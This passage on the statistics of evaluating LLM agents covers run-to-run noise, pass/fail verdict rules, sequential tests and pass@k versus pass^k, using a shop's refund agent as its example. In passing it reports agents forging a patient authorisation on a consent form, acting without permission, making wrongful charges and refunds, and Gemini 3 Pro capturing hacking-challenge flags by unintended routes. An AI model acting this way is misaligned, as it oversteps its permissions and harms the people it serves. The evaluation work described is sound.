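The shop's agent relies on an order database, a network connection and a computer, all of which can behave differently from one run to the next. Testers can rule out the tools as a cause by replacing them with simulated ones. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* gives its agents ten simulated tools, such as a calendar and an email program, that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs comes from the model. This makes the test less realistic, because a customer-service agent will encounter failed lookups in real use, and the shop may well want to know whether the agent pays a refund when it can't see the purchase date.

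Real tools also change over time. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. They found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, and they list changes in outside software after a benchmark's release as one cause of such defects. Repairing the tasks raised scores by up to 12 points, although the ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed. Someone who repeats a test a year later with the same files may therefore be running a different test.

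The machine running a test can also affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of machine faults. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a strict cap and killed any run that exceeded it even for a moment, whereas the leaderboard's system tolerated a short overshoot.

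Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from the strict cap to no cap. Machine faults fell from 5.8% of runs under the strict cap to 2.1% when agents could use three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% with no cap. The success rate barely changed up to three times the recommended amount, because most of the runs that the strict cap had killed would have failed anyway. It rose by almost four percentage points between that setting and no cap, which made the total difference between the strict cap and no cap six points.

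The faults can't account for the late rise, since they fell by only 1.6 points over the same range. With more memory, the agent could use methods that hadn't been possible before. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of standard software. This works with generous memory, but under a tight cap the run fails during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

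The study involves two different problems. A brief spike in memory use that ends one run but not the next is chance, and its effect will average out over more runs. A different cap changes the success probability itself, which more runs will not correct. Two laboratories that use different caps are therefore giving different tests, even if both report the same benchmark name.

The effect varies from test to test. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, giving agents five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that evaluators state both the resources they guarantee and the point at which they kill a run. It also recommends that readers distrust leaderboard gaps below three points until they know the set-ups match.

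Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, and gave every task a time limit of eight hours. According to the developers, leading models now rarely or never run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the time limit or the cap on its output. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, while Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A time limit can favour a concise model over a verbose one even when both would eventually solve the task.

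Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model's server responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. They haven't measured this, so it is only a plausible suspicion. If it is right, fifty refund conversations run on one busy afternoon are not independent, since the same slow server affects all of them. Anthropic suggests running tests at several times of day and on several days.

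### Simulated people and model judges

When a language model plays the customer, its output can vary between runs for the same reasons the agent's can. The customer's wording changes, the agent responds to the new wording, and the customer then responds to that. Even a deterministic agent would give different answers from run to run, because it would receive different messages. How much this matters depends on how tightly the evaluator scripts the customer.

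A judge model can give different results for the same finished run. *MemCode* names borderline judge decisions as one possible reason its repeated scores differed. In the refund test, an agent that writes "I'll see what I can do about your money" might pass on one reading and fail on the next.

To isolate this variation, an evaluator can have the judge grade one record several times, as Barres and colleagues did.

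## Verdicts from many runs

If identical runs can end differently, the pass criterion must allow for chance. *Statement 26* of the Australian government's testing rules for public agencies requires them to define how they decide whether a test case has passed. It warns that for a non-deterministic system a single run "may not be sufficient to determine success or failure", and it suggests repeated runs and thresholds. It also cites the EU's rule on driver drowsiness as an example of a regulation with a statistical approach. But it doesn't specify a number of runs or a tolerated error, so an agency that required two successes in three runs could reasonably say that it had complied.

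### Four things to write down first

A statistical verdict follows from a rule with four parts, which the evaluator writes down before the first run:

1. The pass threshold, θ. The shop might choose 0.85.
2. The tolerated rate of false passes.
3. The tolerated rate of false fails, meaning the chance that an agent at or above the threshold fails.
4. The number of runs, or a rule for when to stop.

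The order matters because every part is easy to adjust afterwards to fit the results. An evaluator who sees 41 successes in 50 runs and then chooses a threshold of 0.70 has learned very little about whether the agent is good enough.

No practical number of runs can distinguish an agent with p = 0.849 from one with p = 0.851, so the shop has to specify how far above the threshold an agent must be before wrongly failing it would be a real loss. That margin and the error rates then determine the number of runs.

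Bhardwaj groups the two error rates and the number of runs into a "test triple", (α, β, n). He defines α as the rate of false fails, but his theorem about the verdict rule uses α to limit false passes. Readers comparing reports need to check which error each Greek letter stands for.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Under Bhardwaj's rule, the evaluator makes n runs and computes a confidence interval for p. The agent passes if the whole interval lies at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies below it. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the verdict is "inconclusive".

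He uses the *Wilson interval*, which contains every value of p that is reasonably compatible with the observed rate. For each candidate p, the standard deviation of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), as for the urn. The 95% interval keeps the candidates that lie within z = 1.96 of these standard deviations of the observed rate, p̂. At its two ends, therefore,

(p̂ − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n.

This is a quadratic equation in p, and its solutions are

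p = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Suppose that the shop's agent refuses the refund in 90% of the runs, against a threshold of 0.85.

| Refusals | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 0.786 to 0.957 | inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 0.826 to 0.945 | inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 0.851 to 0.934 | pass |

Bhardwaj works through the same three cases, and his printed limits differ from these by up to 0.003. The pass is narrow, since with 179 refusals the lower limit would have been 0.845 and the verdict inconclusive.

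A shortcut to the verdict is to pass the agent if its observed rate reaches θ + z√(θ(1 − θ)/n). For a threshold of 0.85, this cut-off is 0.949 with 50 runs, so the agent needs 48 refusals, and just under 0.900 with 200 runs, so it needs 180. The three-valued rule is equivalent to two cut-offs, one for passing and one for failing, and the gap between them shrinks as the number of runs increases.

### How many runs it takes

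Knowing the cut-offs, the shop can work out how often agents of different quality would pass.

| Success probability | Passes with 50 runs | Passes with 200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| just below 0.85 | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 11% | 56% |
| 0.95 | 54% | over 99% |

False passes are rare in both columns. A 95% interval misses the true value about 5% of the time, but only about half of those misses are on the side that produces a false pass.

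Good agents bear the cost of this caution. With 50 runs, an agent that refuses 90% of the time will get "inconclusive" in almost nine tests out of ten, although it is five points above the threshold. To give an agent with true probability p₁ a 90% chance of passing, the shop needs roughly

n = [(1.96√(θ(1 − θ)) + 1.28√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − θ)]²

runs, where 1.28 is the figure that corresponds to 90%. That is about 470 runs for an agent at 0.90 and about 100 for one at 0.95. The margin appears squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the bill.

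All of this assumes that the runs are independent and the check is accurate. Bhardwaj mentions that some providers store and reuse their answers to identical requests, in which case 200 runs could contain far fewer than 200 separate draws. He recommends varying the seeds and the order of the runs. A lenient judge model inflates the pass rate. If it passes every good run and one bad run in ten, an agent with p = 0.84 will appear to have p = 0.856, and more runs will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure.

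### Cut-offs without error rates

A simpler rule sets a minimum success rate without computing an interval. An evaluator might run the test 10 to 50 times and pass the agent if its observed success rate reaches 0.8, or 1.0 where safety is critical.

An agent's chance of passing depends heavily on whether the test uses 10 runs or 50. An agent with p = 0.7 will reach 80% in 38% of ten-run tests but in only 8% of fifty-run tests. The gap is wider in the safety-critical version, where an agent with p = 0.95 has a 60% chance of ten successes in ten runs but an 8% chance of fifty in fifty. A developer who wants to pass that version therefore has a reason to make as few runs as the rule allows.

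A raw cut-off is a valid statistical rule if the testers have calculated its error rates and find them acceptable. For example, requiring ten successes in ten runs passes 11% of agents with a 0.8 probability of success on each run and rejects 40% of those with a 0.95 probability.

Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years computers would play his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Later organisers turned this forecast into a well-known pass mark, although Turing had not specified a number of interrogators.

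In June 2014, five chatbots each faced 30 judges in a Turing test at the Royal Society in London. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed by fooling 33% of its judges. The pass mark was "more than 30%". The organisers' paper, *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015), reports that exactly 10 of the 30 judges failed to identify Goostman as a machine. With one fewer, the program would have scored exactly 30% and failed.

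Ten out of 30 gives a Wilson interval of 0.19 to 0.51, so the result is inconclusive under the three-valued rule. A program that fooled judges 25% of the time in the long run would get ten or more out of 30 in about one event in five. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (Shah, 2014) reports earlier scores for Goostman of 25% in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012. The organisers would have needed about 730 judges for an observed rate of one third to put the whole interval above 30% at this level of confidence.

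The check was also unsettled. Warwick and Shah count a judge who answered "unsure" as fooled, and at least two of the ten judges they count as fooled gave that answer. At most eight judges, or 27%, therefore took the program for a human, which is below the mark as the university described it. Counting the judges who misidentified the human in the other conversation would raise the score to 13 out of 30, or 43%. Warwick and Shah prefer 33% and argue for it openly, but a scoring rule chosen in advance would have been more convincing. Even 13 out of 30 would have been inconclusive, because its interval starts at 0.27.

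### Wald's sequential test

A fixed number of runs is wasteful when the answer becomes clear early. If the shop's agent pays the refund in each of its first eight runs, another 192 are unnecessary. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for stopping early while still controlling the error rates, and Bhardwaj adapts it to AI agents.

The evaluator picks two success probabilities, one that is clearly good enough and one that is clearly too low. Take 0.90 and 0.80, with a tolerated error of 5% in each direction. The test then goes as follows:

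1. Start with a score of 0.
2. Make one run. Add 0.118 to the score for a success, or subtract 0.693 for a failure.
3. If the score has reached +2.944, stop and pass the agent.
4. If the score has reached −2.944, stop and fail the agent.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The numbers come from comparing the two candidates. A success is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 times as likely for the good agent as for the bad one, and the natural logarithm of 1.125 is 0.118. A failure is half as likely (0.10 against 0.20), and the logarithm of one half is −0.693. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so the score measures how strongly all the runs so far favour one candidate over the other. The limit of 2.944 is the logarithm of 0.95/0.05 = 19.

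This controls the errors because any series of runs that ends in a pass is at least 19 times as probable for an agent with p = 0.90 as for one with p = 0.80. Adding up all such series shows that the agent at 0.80 passes at most one nineteenth as often as the agent at 0.90, or at most 5.3% of the time. The same argument works in reverse for false fails.

Twenty-five straight successes bring the score to 2.945, just enough to pass. One failure cancels nearly six successes, so an agent that fails once needs 31 successes to pass. Five failures in a row end the test at the lower limit.

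By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 72 runs on average if p = 0.90 and about 60 if p = 0.80. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 130. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with these error rates has a lower average at either value. But a test can continue well past 130 runs if the agent's p lies between the two values, because its score then moves up and down without a strong trend.

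When such a test does end, an agent with p = 0.85 passes about 43% of the time. The test is working as designed, because the evaluator who chose 0.80 and 0.90 accepted either verdict for any pass rate in between. An evaluator who cares about the verdict at 0.85 has to choose two values closer together, which requires more runs.

### Looking at an ordinary interval too often

Recomputing the Wilson interval after every run and stopping as soon as it clears the threshold avoids Wald's arithmetic but makes a wrong verdict more likely, because each check is another chance for a wrong verdict and the evaluator stops at the first one.

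If the first run fails, the Wilson interval is 0 to 0.79, which lies entirely below 0.85. An agent with p = 0.90 would therefore fail the whole test after a single run one time in ten.

An evaluator who ignores failing verdicts and keeps running the test until the agent passes is also more likely to pass an agent that should fail. After 22 straight successes, the lower end of the interval is above the 0.85 threshold, so the agent passes. An agent with one failure can pass at run 34, one with two failures at run 45, and so on up to eight failures at run 100. An agent just below the threshold has about a 9% chance of passing at some point within 100 runs. If the evaluator checks only once, at run 100, that agent's chance of passing is under 3%.

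Error rates become much worse with more looks and more models. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes an experiment that checked the rankings of six equally good models 200 times as results came in, at a nominal error rate of 5%. Methods designed for a fixed sample made an error in 30% to 51% of the repetitions of the experiment. The same methods erred in less than 4% with a single planned look, so the repeated looks caused the increase.

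Statisticians have a remedy, the *confidence sequence*. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a series of intervals, one after each observation. In 95% of cases, every interval in the series contains the true value. An evaluator can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. In the experiment with the six tied models, a test of this kind erred only 1.6% of the time.

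One way to build such a guarantee is to imagine a gambler who suspects that the shop's agent is above the threshold. He starts with one dollar and bets on success in each run, at odds that would be fair or worse for him if p were 0.85 or less. If p is that low, his chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20, however long he plays. So whenever he reaches 20 dollars, the evaluator can reject the low value and pass the agent. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) uses bets like these to decide whether a given model is among the best K of a group.

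For a fixed threshold, *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a rule that resembles the three-valued verdict, except that the evaluator keeps sampling after an inconclusive result. The evaluator certifies the rate of bad answers as acceptable once the whole interval lies below the limit, and as unacceptable once the whole interval lies above it. At any given number of runs, this interval is wider than one designed for a single look, so an evaluator who knows they'll look only once has no reason to use it.

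### The claim that pass/fail testing detects nothing

In Bhardwaj's experiments, tests based on passes and failures had a detection power of 0%, while his alternative, "behavioral fingerprinting", reached 86%. If this result held generally, it would undermine most of this section. A fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers that describe a run, such as how often the agent used each tool, how long its output was and how much the run cost. The method tests whether the average fingerprint has changed between two versions of an agent.

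Power is the probability that a test detects a real change. In these experiments every model passed every run, before and after, so there was no drop in the success probability to detect, and a pass/fail test that reports no drop is correct. Bhardwaj makes this point in his discussion of the results, where he explains that his power figure measures sensitivity to changes in behaviour, but the paper's summary omits it.

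His own opening example shows that pass/fail testing can detect a drop in accuracy. An agent sends 93% of support tickets to the right department on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after a provider quietly updated the model. With 100 runs and a threshold of 0.85, the three-valued rule would fail the Wednesday agent about 95% of the time.

The 86% is hard to interpret because Bhardwaj leaves experiments with deliberately planted faults to a later version of the paper, and without a known fault it's hard to tell a detection from a false alarm. An agent could well start writing shorter answers without getting worse, too. The underlying idea still seems sound, since a pass or a failure is a single bit and a run contains much more information. A shift in fingerprints might be a good reason to schedule more runs, but it can't replace a verdict on whether the agent refuses refunds.

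The perfect scores also affect the paper's figure for the runs saved by sequential testing. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average, 78% fewer than the fixed test's 100. The standard deviation was zero, as expected if every run succeeded. The saving will usually be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails, closer to the figure of about 45% in the example with p = 0.90.

### Who has to prove what

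Under Bhardwaj's scheme for releasing software, a pass leads to release, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person, who may release the software anyway. He defends this as realistic because teams will sometimes accept uncertainty if somebody is watching.

The weakness is that the developer can make an inconclusive result more likely by choosing a small number of runs. With five runs and a threshold of 0.85, no agent can pass, because even five successes give an interval that starts at 0.57. But an agent needs only three successes to avoid failing. A poor agent with p = 0.6 will get at least three 68% of the time, whereas it would almost certainly fail a test of 200 runs. If the reviewer tends to accept inconclusive results, the developer of a poor agent has an incentive to do as few runs as possible.

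So whoever wants to rely on the claim should probably have to prove it. After an inconclusive test, the shop can't yet tell its owners that the agent refuses at least 85% of the time, and a critic can't yet announce that the agent falls short. If a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, releasing the agent under supervision may still be sensible, but the shop should record that as a decision to take a risk.

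Evaluators can also shift the burden of proof without noticing. When Bhardwaj compares a new version of an agent with an old one, he presumes the opposite, that the new version passes unless the runs show a significant drop. That rule alone would again reward small tests, so he also requires enough runs to detect a drop of the size that matters. Without enough runs, the verdict is inconclusive. Anyone who reads "no significant regression" in a report should check whether the test met this requirement.

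### Paying for the runs

Bhardwaj estimates that a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each, at 5 to 15 dollars per run, would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars every time a developer changed something. That is a serious objection to repeated runs of long, expensive tasks, but a much weaker one for short tasks. His own 7,605 runs cost 227 dollars, or about three cents each. At that price, the shop could make 470 refund runs for 14 dollars.

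Stopping early helps most when the result is far from the cutoff. *Rank Confidence Sequences* determined whether each of 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using only 6.2% of the full set of answers, because most of the models were nowhere near third place. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) report using 80% less computation on a leaderboard for models that handle images, in return for accepting an interval 2.5 points wide. Both savings come from asking fewer questions, but the same reasoning applies to repeating a task fewer times.

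A low cap on the number of runs can cancel these savings. For routine checks, Bhardwaj recommends a sequential test with at most 30 runs, which he considers adequate for detecting drops of 15 points or more. That is far too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.80 from 0.90 with 5% error rates. An agent could pass only by succeeding in all of its first 25 runs, which an agent with p = 0.90 does 7% of the time. Nearly all the money would go on inconclusive results. A team that can afford only 30 runs should test for a larger difference and say so in the report.

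### Fifty scenarios at once

Error rates that look small for one scenario add up over many. Suppose the shop tests 50 scenarios, from late returns to stolen cards, and the agent is slightly below the threshold in every one. If each test has a 2.5% chance of a false pass and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or 72%. A report listing the scenarios in which the agent is reliable would then probably include at least one in which it isn't.

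The usual fix is the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which Bhardwaj adopts. It uses each scenario's *p-value*, which here is the probability that an agent exactly at the threshold would do at least as well as this agent did. The evaluator sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. The scenarios before that point pass. This keeps the chance of any false pass among the 50 scenarios at or below 5%.

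The correction makes each scenario harder to pass. With 200 runs and a threshold of 0.85, the first scenario on the list needs 185 successes, instead of the 180 needed for a scenario tested alone.

Whether the shop needs the correction depends on what it intends to claim. Bhardwaj's suite passes only if every scenario passes, so extra scenarios can't make a false pass more likely. An agent that is too weak in even one scenario would still have to pass that one by chance. The danger is a false fail, because each additional scenario is another chance for a capable agent to fail the suite by bad luck.

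Inconclusive results are an even bigger obstacle, because a single one makes the whole suite inconclusive. An agent with a 99% chance of passing each of 50 scenarios will pass all of them only 61% of the time. With 50 runs per scenario, an agent with a true success rate of 0.95 passes each scenario 54% of the time and will practically never pass them all, even though its rate is ten points above the threshold in every scenario. A team that requires a pass in every scenario therefore needs far more runs per scenario than one that tests a single scenario, or it must decide in advance which few scenarios have to pass.

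## Success at least once, on average, or every time

A team that runs every scenario several times has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose the shop runs each of its 50 scenarios five times and reports "80% passed". That could mean the agent succeeded at least once in 40 scenarios, in all five runs of 40 scenarios, or in 200 of the 250 runs. The same 250 records will usually give a different percentage under each definition.

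The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds is called *pass@k*, and the probability that all k succeed is *pass^k*. Between them lies the *mean rate*, the share of all runs that succeed. For a single scenario with success probability p and independent runs,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ.

If the shop's agent refuses the wrongful refund 90% of the time, its pass@5 is 99.999% and its pass^5 is 59%. For a single scenario, the success rate p determines all three measures, so they carry the same information. Requiring a pass^5 of at least 90%, for example, is the same as requiring a p of at least 0.979. The choice of measure matters more when the evaluator averages over scenarios that differ in difficulty.

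### Two agents with the same mean

An erratic agent might succeed half the time in each of the 50 scenarios, while a steady agent might always succeed in 25 of them and never in the other 25.

| Measure | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@5 | 97% | 50% |
| Mean rate | 50% | 50% |
| pass^5 | 3% | 50% |

One run of each scenario would hardly distinguish the two agents, because the steady agent scores exactly 25 and the erratic one usually scores between 21 and 29. A second run shows the difference, because the steady agent fails in the same 25 scenarios again.

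For a shop, the steady agent is far more useful, since staff can take over the 25 scenarios it can't handle. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) likewise argues that developers can target failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that shift between tasks from run to run. But for a programmer who can test every attempt and discard the bad ones, the erratic agent is nearly twice as good.

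These two agents are the extreme cases for a mean of 50%. In general, pass^5 lies between the mean's fifth power and the mean itself. The evaluator therefore needs to run each task repeatedly to find out where in this range an agent falls.

### Estimating both from the same runs

The usual estimates start from m runs of a task, of which c succeeded, and ask what would happen if someone picked k of those m runs at random. Write C(m, k) for the number of ways to pick k runs from m. The pick contains only failures in C(m − c, k) of those ways and only successes in C(c, k) of them, so

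estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k).

The evaluator computes these estimates for each task and averages them over the tasks. For a task with nine successes in ten runs, 126 of the 252 possible sets of five runs exclude the one failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%.

If an agent's true success rate p is 0.9, its chance of passing five runs out of five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Over many repetitions of the ten-run test, the counting method averages this correct value, whereas raising the observed rate to the fifth power averages 65%. The second method gives 59% when the agent passes nine of the ten runs, but the agent passes all ten about a third of the time, and the method then gives 100%. However, the counting method requires at least k runs of each task.

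With k = 1, both formulas reduce to c/m, so papers often label the mean rate "pass@1". Bjarnason and colleagues complain that most of those papers compute it from one run per task, and that too few report the number of runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues credit pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation, *Evaluating large language models trained on code*, by Mark Chen and colleagues. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that works. They credit pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 customer-service test, where every customer needs to be handled correctly.

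### How far apart the figures are in practice

In the repeated coding runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. The same runs give a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) of 52.9% and a pass^5 (success in all five) of 15.5%. Someone could therefore make the same system look strong or weak by choosing which of these correct figures to quote.

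Five runs of a task either all succeed, all fail, or give mixed results, so pass@5 minus pass^5 is the share of tasks with mixed results. For DeepSWE-preview, this share is 37.4%. If every task had been equally hard for the agent, its mean success rate of 34.4% would have produced a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 below 1%. The measured figures are much closer together, so the agent must nearly always solve many of the tasks and almost never solve others.

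Devstral 2 with the nano-agent scaffold had a mean of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Its score was 1.4 times DeepSWE-preview's by pass@5, 1.8 times by the mean, and more than three times by pass^5.

Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one. These descriptions are reasonable as long as k is reported with the figure, because pass@k rises and pass^k falls with more runs. Their introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. According to their results section, however, that figure is the largest rise from the mean to pass@5, and DeepSWE-preview's full gap between best-case and worst-case performance is wider.

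*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, November 2026) resembles the example of the erratic and steady agents. It turns 47 real cases of patient advocacy into simulations. In one case, the agent has to get a patient a new walker by finding out who pays for it, obtaining a prescription and placing the order. A run passes only if the agent reaches every required outcome, has permission and evidence for what it does, and takes no prohibited action. *BABA-Bench* ran 14 models three times on each case and reports both the mean pass rate and Pass³, the share of cases in which all three runs passed.

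Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 each passed 74 of 141 runs (52.5%), with three runs on each of 47 cases. Grok 4.6 passed all three runs in 18 cases (38.3%), but Claude Opus 5 did so in only 13 (27.7%). Claude Opus 5's other 35 passes must therefore have come from at least 18 cases in which it also failed. GPT-5.6 Terra had a lower mean than either, 46.1%, but passed all three runs in 17 cases, so it ranks above Claude Opus 5 on that measure. These results don't establish which model is steadier in general, because a difference of four or five cases out of 47 could easily be chance. Vasudevan and colleagues decline to rank the leading models.

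### One success in up to 200 attempts

The one-success rule matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes hacking challenges in which the model had to capture a "flag", typically a piece of text hidden inside a protected system. Google ran each challenge 10 to 200 times, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted it as solved if at least one attempt captured the flag.

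Under this rule, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish.

"Solved" means something quite different after 10 attempts than after 200.

| Success probability per attempt | Chance of "solved" with 10 attempts | Chance of "solved" with 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
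| 0.001 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.005 | 5% | 63% |
| 0.02 | 18% | 98% |
| 0.10 | 65% | over 99% |

A model that captures the flag in one of every 50 attempts on average will probably fail the challenge if it gets ten tries and almost certainly pass if it gets 200. To have a 50% chance of solving the challenge, it needs a success probability per attempt of about 6.7% with ten attempts but only 0.35% with 200. So the increase from six to eleven solved challenges is a fair measure of progress only if the older models had as many attempts as the new one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses cybersecurity again, and a fair comparison between the two reports also depends on the number of attempts in each.

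More attempts also give a model more chances to reach the flag in a way the designers did not intend, as Gemini 3 Pro did on two of the eleven challenges it solved. Google's experts read the records, judged that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted both as solved. That seems right for this purpose, because wrongly concluding that a model is dangerous leads to some unnecessary precautions, while the opposite mistake could leave a real danger unnoticed.

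On multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, Google asks each question several times and reports the overall share of correct answers, instead of applying the one-success rule it uses in some other tests. That rule would be useless here, because someone guessing among four options has a 94% chance of getting at least one right answer in ten tries.

In the report's tests of machine-learning research, the agent gets 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and for most tasks Google takes the best score. On one task the agent can't see its own scores, so it can't tell which attempt went best, and Google uses the average instead. Taking the best of several attempts is useful only if someone can identify the best one.

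Some cybersecurity tests report an average as their main result. The company Turing ran six model configurations three times on each of the 200 tasks in its CyberStrike benchmark. Its headline figure is the mean success rate of the best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 31.5%. Even if the tasks were equally hard, this figure shouldn't be compared with Google's 11 out of 12, which counts tasks solved at least once.

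### Who gets to try again

The right measure depends mostly on whether the user can retry and how much a failed attempt harms them. Someone trying to break into a company's network may be able to run an agent hundreds of times and needs only one success. For that threat, pass@k with a large k is a better measure than the mean, and an evaluator who reported "succeeds in 2% of attempts" would make a serious risk look negligible.

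But the argument holds only if attempts take little time or money and failures go unnoticed. If the first failed attempt sets off an alarm, the attacker has perhaps one or two tries, and pass@200 greatly exaggerates what they can do. Pass@200 can also underestimate the attacker, because its formula treats attempts as independent, whereas a human attacker can read the failed attempts and give the agent a hint.

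Google describes the aim of its hacking tests as estimating how much the model would lower the average cost of an attack. Recording a challenge only as "solved" leaves out the success rate, which affects that cost. A model with a success probability of 0.02 needs 50 attempts on average to capture the flag, while one with a probability of 0.5 needs two. With 200 attempts, both would almost certainly be recorded as having solved the challenge, but if attempts cost the same, an attacker would pay about 25 times as much for a success with the first model. Publishing the number of successes and attempts for every challenge would let readers calculate whichever measure they need.

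Retrying also doesn't help when an agent makes the same mistake every time. In one BABA-Bench case, about a patient who wants a mobility scooter, sixteen runs reached all the required outcomes, but none passed because the agent put a false patient authorisation on a consent form every time. Vasudevan and colleagues found that when a model acted without permission in a case, it did so in at least two of its three runs 68% of the time. A few more attempts would add little to pass@k on such cases, but requiring a person to check every consent form might help a great deal.

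### What every-time success can and can't promise

The shop can't recover a wrongful refund by having the agent try again, so pass^k is a suitable measure, provided that k is about the number of chances the agent has to make a mistake before someone checks its work. If 20 customers a week ask for a refund they aren't entitled to, an agent that refuses 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting through the week without a wrongful payment. An agent that refuses 90% of the time has a 12% chance.

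This standard is harsh, and sometimes it is the wrong one. If each wrongful refund costs the shop about 40 dollars and nothing else, the shop should care about the total, which depends on the mean rate. An agent that refuses 95% of the time will wrongly refund about one of the 20 customers each week, at a cost of about 40 dollars. The expected cost is the same whether the mistakes are spread evenly or always concern the same kind of request. Using the mean also avoids having to choose k. But the mean doesn't distinguish between a pattern of mistakes that staff could easily work around and one that they can't predict.

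Researchers at Princeton University similarly argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times, and scored the results on twelve metrics.

The metrics cover four properties. *Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, including the steps it takes and the resources it uses. *Robustness* is whether it copes with changed wording, changed data formats and faulty tools. *Predictability* is whether it can predict when it is likely to fail. *Safety* is how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results.

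Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined score for the first three properties barely improved. The researchers call their findings preliminary and note that they used only a few benchmarks, and newer models may have done better. Any raw measure of agreement between runs should also lag accuracy somewhat. A model that always fails a task is perfectly consistent, and if it improves enough to succeed half the time, its results become as inconsistent as they can be, even though it is more useful. Pass^k is therefore usually a better guide for a buyer than consistency alone, because an agent that fails every time scores zero on it.

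Pass^k is very sensitive to errors the agent didn't cause. If a check wrongly fails one good run in 50, a perfect agent will have a measured mean of 98%, but a pass^5 of 90% and a pass^20 of 67%. The Princeton researchers found a related problem with τ-bench, where wrong answer keys made agents look overconfident about tasks they had solved. When the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

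Repeating a scenario word for word also tests only part of what the shop means by "every time". The Princeton study found that agents often handled technical faults well, such as a tool timing out, but could fail because someone rephrased a request.

Finally, all three measures count every failure equally, however serious it is. A customer-service agent that leaves out a polite closing line can get the same score as one that charges the wrong card. The Princeton researchers had a language model read the full record of each τ-bench run, quote any rule the agent broke and rate how serious the violation was. The most common violations across all the models were wrong charges and wrong refunds.

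## Reproducibility and what a fixed seed secures

Suppose the shop reports publicly that its agent refused the refund in 48 of 50 runs. A sceptic could test that figure in three ways, and people use "reproducible" for all of them.

In a *replay*, the sceptic runs the same software with the same seeds and expects the same fifty conversations, word for word. In a *repetition*, they make fifty fresh runs under the same specification and expect a compatible rate, though not necessarily an equal one. If the fresh runs gave 43 refusals, the gap of ten percentage points would be about 1.8 times its standard deviation, which chance could well produce. With 36 refusals, chance would be a poor explanation. In an *independent replication*, another team writes its own customer, uses its own software, and sees whether it reaches the same conclusion about the agent.

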